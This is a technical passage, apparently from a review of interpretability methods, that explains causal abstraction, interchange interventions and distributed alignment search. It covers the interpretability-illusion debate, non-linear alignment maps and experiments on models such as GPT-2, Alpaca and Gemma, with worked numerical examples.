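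The new variables also violate the causal Markov condition. If the positions are independent and equally variable, C and D are correlated at 0.8, although neither causes the other. C and D are only another description of the positions at the same moment, so the positions are not a hidden common cause of them.

Redescribing a system with new variables can also change its causal graph. Suppose A causes B by the rule B = 3A + noise, and we define C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Changing C while holding D fixed changes A. This later changes B, which is part of D, so C affects D. By similar reasoning, D affects C, so the graph of C and D has a loop, although the graph of A and B has only one arrow. Spirtes finds that once the system has settled, C equals D minus a noise term, and D equals 4/3 of C plus another noise term.

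Most people would say that the positions are the real variables and that C and D are artificial. Spirtes finds some support for this in physics, because changing C alone would require simultaneously moving two separate particles by coordinated amounts. But he points out that this test cannot decide between variables such as personality traits, which do not occupy separate places. It does not help with neural networks either, because a researcher can overwrite every activation in a layer at once, so intervening on a combination of neurons is no harder than intervening on a single one.

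### Rotating the activations

Networks often represent a concept by a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Geiger and colleagues explain the consequences with a tiny network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its first layer turns the pair (p, q) through 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons contains some of both:

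H1 = 0.94p + 0.34q

H2 = −0.34p + 0.94q

output = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" if the output is positive. This happens only when p and q are both 1, which gives an output of about 0.08, so the network is always right.

The natural algorithm copies p and q into two variables and then checks that both are 1. Suppose we match its first variable with H1. Let p and q both be 1 in the base input, and let only p be 1 in the source input. The first variable is 1 in both runs, so replacing its base value with its source value should make no difference. But H1 falls from 1.28 to 0.94, because it also depends on q, and the network's output falls to −0.26, which means "false". The match gives the right answer for the other 15 combinations of base and source, so a small sample could easily miss the failure.

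The remedy is to undo the rotation before intervening. The new coordinates are

Z1 = 0.94H1 − 0.34H2

Z2 = 0.34H1 + 0.94H2

and they equal p and q exactly. To replace Z1, we calculate both coordinates for the base run, put in the source's value of Z1, turn the result back into values for H1 and H2, and let the network continue. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), the coordinates change from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The neurons change from 0.34 and 0.94 to 1.28 and 0.60, and the output becomes 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. With these coordinates, the algorithm is right for every combination.

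This is a hard intervention on Z1 but a soft intervention on the neurons, because we can't choose the neurons' new values in advance. To set Z1 to 1, we have to set H1 and H2 to 1.28 and 0.60 if Z2 is 1, but to 0.94 and −0.34 if Z2 is 0. Z2 in turn depends on the values the neurons would have had without the intervention. The intervention therefore uses the neurons' old mechanism, like adding $10,000 to whatever a person would have earned. Geiger and colleagues extended their theory to cover such changes, which they call interventionals.

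### Distributed alignment search

The designers of the tiny network knew the angle because they had chosen it. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues look for a suitable rotation with distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates that will stand for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
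3. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable to be replaced. Run the algorithm with these replacements and record its output.
4. Run the network on the same inputs. Rotate the activations, replace the chosen coordinates with those from the source runs, rotate back, and finish the run.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the algorithm's output becomes more probable, then return to step 3 with new inputs.

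The quantity to reduce in step 5, the loss, is

−Σ log p(algorithm's output | base input, intervention),

where p is the probability that the network assigns after the intervention, and the sum runs over the training examples. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if this probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. The search changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights as they were. Researchers then fix the rotation and calculate its interchange intervention accuracy on combinations of inputs that they kept out of the training.

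The loss depends only on the final output, so it does not directly measure whether the chosen coordinates hold the algorithm's intermediate result when the network runs undisturbed. The search can also adjust many numbers at once. A rotation in two dimensions has one adjustable number, the angle, but a rotation of 768 activations has 294,528. The search might therefore find coordinates that change the output in the right way even though the network does not normally use them for that purpose.

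### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this happens in practice. They begin with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + h3

The signal seems to pass through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while h2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero.

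Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Replacing h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. But suppose a researcher uses the sum h1 + h2 and the difference h1 − h2 as coordinates, and replaces only the sum. The sum rises from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced h3. The information about the source input comes from the disconnected unit, h1, but it changes the output through the dormant unit, h2.

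Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the network completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction carrying the order of the names in that MLP and, for comparison, in the sum of the outputs of all the layers up to that one. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one, where 100% would remove the advantage, and how often the wrong name scored higher.

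| Replaced part | Reduction in preference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so the activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything else. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, and replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total passed the same checks, where "disconnected" meant disconnected from the three attention heads that mainly use the information.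 Everything the network computes at that word position passes through the running total, so Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as a success for distributed alignment search.

The same results can also be described as the patch separating two directions in the MLP that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that the two descriptions are equivalent, but think it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random matrices have not been trained to carry the order of the names, so this is strong evidence against treating the learned direction as part of the network's method.

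They found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing activations along a single direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact. The edit can create a new route through the layer whether or not the layer stored the fact.

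Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases in real models to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The toy network shows how a desirable explanation can meet the definition. In its three-dimensional activation space, the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1) are at right angles to one another. Activations vary with the input along (1, 1, 0), which corresponds to the sum h1 + h2, and this variation affects the output. The direction (1, −1, 2) is disconnected, because activations vary along it without affecting the output. Activations never vary along (−1, 1, 1), but a change in that direction would affect the output, so it is dormant. These last two directions add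 up to (0, 0, 3), which is the direction of h3. In these coordinates, the supposedly genuine route through h3 combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but answer that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the running total. This is a good answer if the network's components are the units we want to explain. The whole-MLP result of −8% is strong evidence that the MLP does not normally pass on the order of the names, because it does not depend on any choice of coordinates inside the MLP. But it does depend on treating the MLP as one unit, which is itself a choice of variables.

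### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the successful direction changed GPT-2's preferences more than replacing the whole running total did, although the total includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. They prove that, for changes small enough that the network responds almost linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, replacing h1 + h2 raises the output by 4, replacing h1 − h2 lowers it by 4, and replacing both has no effect.

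A learned direction can change a model's answer more than a real change of input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the loss used to learn the direction. The usual loss keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the intervention's effect exceeds that of a real change of input. In their movie review example on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they instead penalised the squared difference from the effect of replacing the input, directions learned just before the output came close to that effect across fourteen models. A direction with a larger effect is therefore not necessarily a cleaner version of the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole state as a reference, because this involves no learning.

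### Maps without restrictions

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if researchers allow all such maps.

The maximum network shows the danger. Algorithm A, which compares the two inputs and returns one of them, scored 50% on the inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1). We can raise this to 100% by inventing a map with two coordinates, the algorithm's variable W and a label R for the input:

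| W | R | Activations (Y1, Y2, Y3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 2, 4) | 3 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0, 4) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 0, 2) | 1 |
| 0 | (3, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The first two rows contain the activations that the network produces. The last two give the activations to use after replacing W, and we chose them only because they produce the output that algorithm A predicts. These four assignments can easily be extended to a reversible map of the whole space. Algorithm A then passes every interchange intervention on these inputs, but the map performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

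Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
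- The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The second assumption ensures that the map can recover the input from the activations, and the third ensures that there are always activations it can output to produce the desired result. Both assumptions are idealised but not far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues show that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with randomly initialised weights almost certainly satisfy the second.

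The proof doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they also ran experiments. They used linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations, and non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks. One task was again to decide whether both pairs match or neither does, with lists of numbers in place of shapes. With linear maps, the score of the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were in the earlier layers. The score was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, and it exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

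Their second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task and models with random weights cannot. The map's accuracy was somewhat lower on the two smallest models after training.

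No kind of map fit a third algorithm for the matching task, which copied the first list and then computed the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small to fit it, since the first list did seem to be recoverable from the activations. Limits on what a map can learn therefore offer some protection, but a researcher could remove it by using a larger map.

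### How far the remedies go

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps' score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear score therefore seems more informative, although Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

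Researchers disagree about whether networks represent their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no non-linear variable is known to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model. But it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss a non-linear variable, so the results would not be evidence that the network has none.

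Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. This is a good test for memorisation, but it does not detect dormant pathways. For example, Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

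Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights and use the score as a baseline. If a map scores 100% on the random network, the same score on a trained one is no evidence about what training produced. This comparison can reveal some cases that new inputs miss, as the random MLP matrices did for the order of the names. It cannot show that a high score on a trained network is wrong, because a sufficiently powerful map would score highly whether or not the network used the algorithm.

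None of these remedies guarantees a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations they could. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. The same problem arose when they started from a circuit, a subset of components that reproduces the network's behaviour, because a network could have several circuits and each circuit could have several interpretations.

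The maximum network has this problem even with linear maps. Algorithm B computes the distance between the inputs. Algorithm C instead starts with x2 and adds E, the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or zero if it does not. To test C, we use the coordinates

E = Y1

Q = ½(Y3 − Y1 + Y2)

R = Y2

On ordinary inputs, Q equals x2. If the base is (1, 3) and the source is (3, 1), replacing E with 2 and keeping Q = 3 and R = 2 gives activations of 2, 2 and 6. The output is 5, and algorithm C also predicts 3 + 2 = 5. The output always matches C's prediction, because the output in these coordinates is Q + E. Both B and C therefore score 100% on every set of inputs, and so does a mirror image of C that starts with x1.

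Allowing only rotations would exclude C, because no rotation of the three activations gives suitable coordinates. But whether the coordinate axes are at right angles seems irrelevant to which algorithm a network uses, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the angles between directions in activation space without changing any output.

Algorithms B and C do not make conflicting predictions about the network, since one describes what happens when we replace Y1 + Y2 and the other describes what happens when we replace E and hold Q and R fixed. Both are accurate, just as the positions of two particles and the variables C and D both accurately describe the particles. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict and control a network. But we cannot use interchange interventions to find out whether the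 network "really" computes the distance.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm without having to identify it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they generate variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, and check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network. A score of 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the networks.

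They tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six algorithms they had written themselves, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method could detect a broad similarity of approach. By their definition, algorithms B and C are not equivalent even though both fit the maximum network. A network whose hidden units hold only x2 and E implements C but cannot implement B, because it no longer contains the distance between the inputs when x2 is larger.

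## What the tests have found in trained networks

Researchers who test a trained network search for the right activations and then try a sample of interventions, so the score they report depends on the search and the sample as well as on the network.

### Comparing sentences

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports an early test of this kind, on networks that classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in confusing ways. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

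The proposed algorithm works up a tree, comparing the matching words in the two sentences, then using those results to compare the matching phrases, and finally comparing the whole sentences. The researchers tested one of these comparisons at a time. For example, the base input might be "some baker eats some stale bread" and "some baker eats some bread". The second sentence follows from the first, because stale bread is bread. In the source input, the second sentence has the narrower object, as with "idea" and "odd idea". If a network compares the objects and uses the result, patching in the result from the source input should change the answer to "neither".

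One of the networks was BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network, which started from random weights. Both scored over 99% on their training examples, but on new examples BERT was right 88.5% of the time and the LSTM 46.3%. The interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree and that the LSTM did not follow it at all. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), BERT partially represents the relation between matching phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread".

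The researchers had trained both BERT and the LSTM to compare phrases as well as whole sentences, so BERT's training had covered the intermediate steps. This makes the result less surprising, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM had the same training.

### Comparing prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested a much larger network, Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights that follows written instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item's price fell between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They used only ranges that were $2.50 to $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones.

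They proposed four algorithms that would each always give the right answer. To find the algorithms' variables in Alpaca, they used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to replace. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy for each algorithm, and the accuracy with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

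| Variable in the algorithm | Random rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 50% | at least 85% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | about 50% | at least 85% |
| The midpoint of the range | about 60% | about 72% |
| The range as a whole | about 60% | about 72% |

The algorithms' predictions differ in the following example. In the base input, the price is $2 and the range is $3 to $8, so the answer is no. In the source input, the price is $8 and the range is $5 to $9, so the price is above the lower bound. If we put that result into the base run, the second algorithm answers yes, because $2 is below the base range's upper bound of $8. If we instead put in the source range's midpoint of $7, the third algorithm still answers no, because $2 is $5 away from that midpoint, which is more than half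 the width of the base range ($2.50).

A random rotation gives a baseline of 60%, because many interventions should leave the answer unchanged. The network's own accuracy of 85% is a rough ceiling, although an intervention occasionally corrects one of the network's mistakes. A score of 72% is therefore about halfway from the baseline to the ceiling. The two rejected algorithms got about that far, while the other two reached the ceiling.

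Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each bound separately. They report that the match held when they changed the inputs and the instructions. The random rotation is a weak baseline because it doesn't show how well a learned rotation could do on a network that does not use the algorithm. The rejected algorithms are better evidence because the same search, with a rotation matrix of 16.8 million entries, could not make them fit, so the search could not fit every algorithm.

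### Different algorithms for different inputs

It was easy to see whether the adding networks A and B first added a and b. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then asked the same question about it. They looked in each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total.

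Up to layer 4, the tests could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fit better than the sum of any other pair, probably because when GPT-2 processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third. But no partial sum fit all the inputs. The total fit perfectly in every layer, but only trivially, because the total is the answer.

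Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the algorithm vary with the input. They ran interchange interventions between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. For each algorithm, they then collected the largest group of inputs they could find that kept the score within the group above a chosen level. Inputs that fit no group went to the trivial algorithm, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. In the 2021 study of sentences, researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which every intervention succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that standard too rigid because a single failure disqualifies a set.

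Combining algorithms helped most when the required score was high. A second task, working out whether a short logical formula is true, had only 64 inputs. In one comparison, no single algorithm scored perfectly on more than half of them, but a combination of two scored perfectly on 75%. Another combination reached 88%. When the required score was only 80%, every algorithm met it on all the inputs, so combining them gave no advantage.

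Some of this gain comes from sorting the inputs after seeing the results. The scores also cover only interventions where the base and source inputs belong to the same group. A group is more convincing if researchers can predict which new inputs belong to it.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if patching works as predicted in both directions, then look for a group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

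They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where each letter stands for a condition that is true half the time. The algorithm's final answer seemed to fit one site in layer 7, with a score of 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether P and Q were both true. When they are not both true, the answer equals R, so on those inputs a site that holds only R will appear to hold the answer.

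We can check this explanation with a calculation. If the site holds only R, a patch gives the wrong result when R is false in the source input (probability 1/2) and exactly one of the two inputs has P and Q both true (probability 3/8). Patches should therefore fail 3/16 of the time, giving a score of about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. They repeated the procedure and found separate sites for "P and Q" and for P. They conclude that the network computes the formula as written, and not as the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

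The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google language model with about two billion weights. The model is given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that it finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were connected. The hypothesis worked well when the statement was among the first three or was the last, and badly when it was in between. The score was 90% on new inputs that a rule based on position assigned to the good group. A classifier that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%.

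An overall average would not have revealed this pattern. An algorithm that scores 81% may fail on about a fifth of interventions of every kind. Or it may succeed whenever the base and source both come from the same 90% of inputs, and fail whenever either comes from the other 10%, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the second case, the algorithm is useless as a guide to how the network handles that 10%.

A high score within a group can also mislead. In their third test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, that represents the language spoken in a given city. The overall score was only 14.3%. They then found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities that each scored about 98%. But if the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the correct prediction is that the answer stays "English", so a patch that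 did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues do not claim that the site represents language in general, and they use the groups to diagnose the failure.

### Easy and difficult interventions

The same problem affects ordinary scores. If the base and source inputs have the same value for a variable, the patch should leave the output unchanged, but so will patching an irrelevant site. If the values differ and the answer should change, the patch has to carry the right information. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports the two kinds of input pairs separately for a task about matching pairs of objects. A researcher who reported only the overall average could raise it by including more input pairs with the same value.

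*Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows how much the size of an intervention can matter. Its first experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. The proposed explanations were smaller networks that kept 256 of these units or merged all 512 into 256. In each test, each of the 256 units had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image, and the researcher checked whether the original and smaller networks still gave the same answer.

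| Smaller network | 10% chance of replacement | 50% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Even 256 random units seem to preserve nearly everything important about the layer on the gentler test, but none of the smaller networks comes close on the harsher one. The two columns measure different things, so neither is the true accuracy. Replacing half the units at once also creates more of the unnatural combinations that Grant and colleagues warned about, so some of the failures may be weak evidence about how the network normally works.

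### Finding the site

Studies that use different tasks and interventions are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described in *MIB* (2025), sets common tasks. In one of its two tracks, researchers receive an algorithm and a network and submit an alignment map for one of the algorithm's variables. The benchmark then tests the map with interchange interventions.

In one task, the model reads a question such as "The sky is blue. What color is the sky?" with four possible answers, and has to give the letter of the right one. The algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is second in a list labelled A, B, C, D, while in the source input it is third in a list labelled W, X, Y, Z. Patching in the position from the source input should make the model answer C, while patching in the letter should make it answer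 Y.

Chang and colleagues compared several methods on this task with Gemma-2-2B. Some select from the individual activations, or from the directions in which the activations vary most. Another selects from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The table gives average scores over five runs.

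| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search in every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT, then distributed alignment search | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT, directions of greatest variation | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Selection from directions of greatest variation | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |
| Selection from autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
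| Selection from individual activations | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |

Distributed alignment search had the best average, but it was worse at finding the letter than two methods that do not learn a rotation. The autoencoder's features were only slightly better than individual activations on average, and worse for the position. They were not the best variables to intervene on here, although people value them because they are often easy to interpret.

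Distributed alignment search is slow because it needs a separate search in every layer. PLOT first narrows the choice of layers. Over many pairs of inputs, it records how replacing each variable changes the algorithm's output and how replacing each candidate site changes the network's output. It then matches variables to sites so that their effects are as similar as possible overall. It can start with whole layers and then move to smaller parts of the best one. In the illustrated run, PLOT placed the position in layer 17 and the letter in layer 24, the order in which the algorithm computes them. Searching only the chosen layers took about a twentieth of the time and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

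One test used a small recurrent network that adds two four-digit binary numbers. The variables were the three carries passed from one column to the next. Distributed alignment search scored 99.1% with or without the PLOT shortcut, which cut the time from 55 seconds to 15.

In 2025, researchers competed to improve on the benchmark's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components were substantially better at finding variables. This may mean that some variables are not linear. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a powerful enough non-linear map can fit almost any algorithm, so researchers need to compare these gains with results from networks that have random weights.

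### Reporting the best of many

A search also inflates the score if researchers report the best result from the same data they used to choose it. Suppose 100 sites all have a true score of 50%, and a researcher tests each with 100 interventions. Luck alone will usually give the best site a score of about 62%. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each site in Alpaca. This was reasonable, because a search can get stuck before it reaches the best rotation, but it also favours lucky runs. Choosing the best of three runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points over the baseline.

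The simplest remedy is to choose the site with one set of inputs and report its score on another. Chang and colleagues use three sets: one to match variables to sites, one to choose the settings, and one for the final score. Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each site. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* suggests dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidate sites. To estimate the scores of 100 sites to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that accurate, a researcher needs 1,659 tests per site, compared with 738 for a single score.

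### A guarantee that survives checking

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* calculates a new confidence interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true score. The researcher can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow for stopping when the results look good, because a researcher who checks often enough will eventually see a lucky result.

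The simplest method spreads the 5% chance of error over all the possible checks. After n tests, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²).

The first check is allowed about a 3% chance of error, the second about 0.8%, and so on, for a total of 5%. After 2,000 tests, the interval extends 7.0 percentage points each way, compared with 3.0 if the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance.

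A second method gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. It uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The interval excludes any value where the gambler's money has grown that much. For groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the interval after 2,000 tests extended about half a percentage point each way.

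The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every test gives a result between 0 and 1.
- The inputs are independent draws from a stated population.
- The interventions also come from a stated population. If the researcher tests likely failures more often, each of those results must count for less.
- The researcher chose the claim before seeing the results, or corrected for the number of claims considered.

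In the digit experiment with a 10% chance of replacement, keeping the most variable units had an estimated score of 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 tests to confirm that the true score was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,141. With a 50% chance of replacement, no smaller network could be shown to reach 90%, however the units were chosen. The scores for merging units and for keeping random ones differed by 3.3 percentage points. The margin of error on this difference was 6.7 points by the simple method, so the difference could have been chance, but only 1.6 points by the betting method.

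The second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. Researchers had already identified the attention heads that supply the right name. Restoring 3 to 13 of these heads recovered an average of 96% to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. For the full set of 13, the betting method took 357 tests to confirm a recovery of at least 95%. The simple method could not confirm this within 2,000 tests, and its intervals were too wide to distinguish the small groups of heads from the large ones.

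A sampler that learned from earlier failures to look for new ones needed more tests than random sampling. To show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, it needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling. To confirm that a good explanation scored at least 90%, it needed 3,800, compared with 1,217.

These guarantees solve the sampling problem, but the tests that fail could still all involve the same kind of input. The paper also states that its method cannot show whether the chosen score measures the right thing. If a learned direction works through a dormant pathway, more tests will make researchers more certain of its score without revealing that pathway.

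### How far the tests have reached

The largest network in these studies is Llama-3.1-8B, and the test on it mostly failed. Alpaca is the largest that matched an algorithm well. Much of the detailed work uses GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

The algorithms are also simple. The tree for comparing sentences is the most elaborate, but BERT matched it only in part. The researchers also tested the tree's comparisons one at a time. The algorithms with high scores have two or three intermediate variables, such as the two price checks, the position and letter of an answer, or the three carries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their hypotheses concern a single variable. They expect small errors could accumulate with several interacting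 variables, until no large group of inputs fits the hypothesis.

The tasks have short answers that are easy to check, and researchers usually choose tasks that the network does well. Li and colleagues discarded every input that the network got wrong, and Wu and colleagues left out the price ranges that caused too many mistakes. This is sensible for studying how a network succeeds, because the network's wrong answers could otherwise make the explanation look wrong. But researchers can learn little from these tests about how networks make mistakes.
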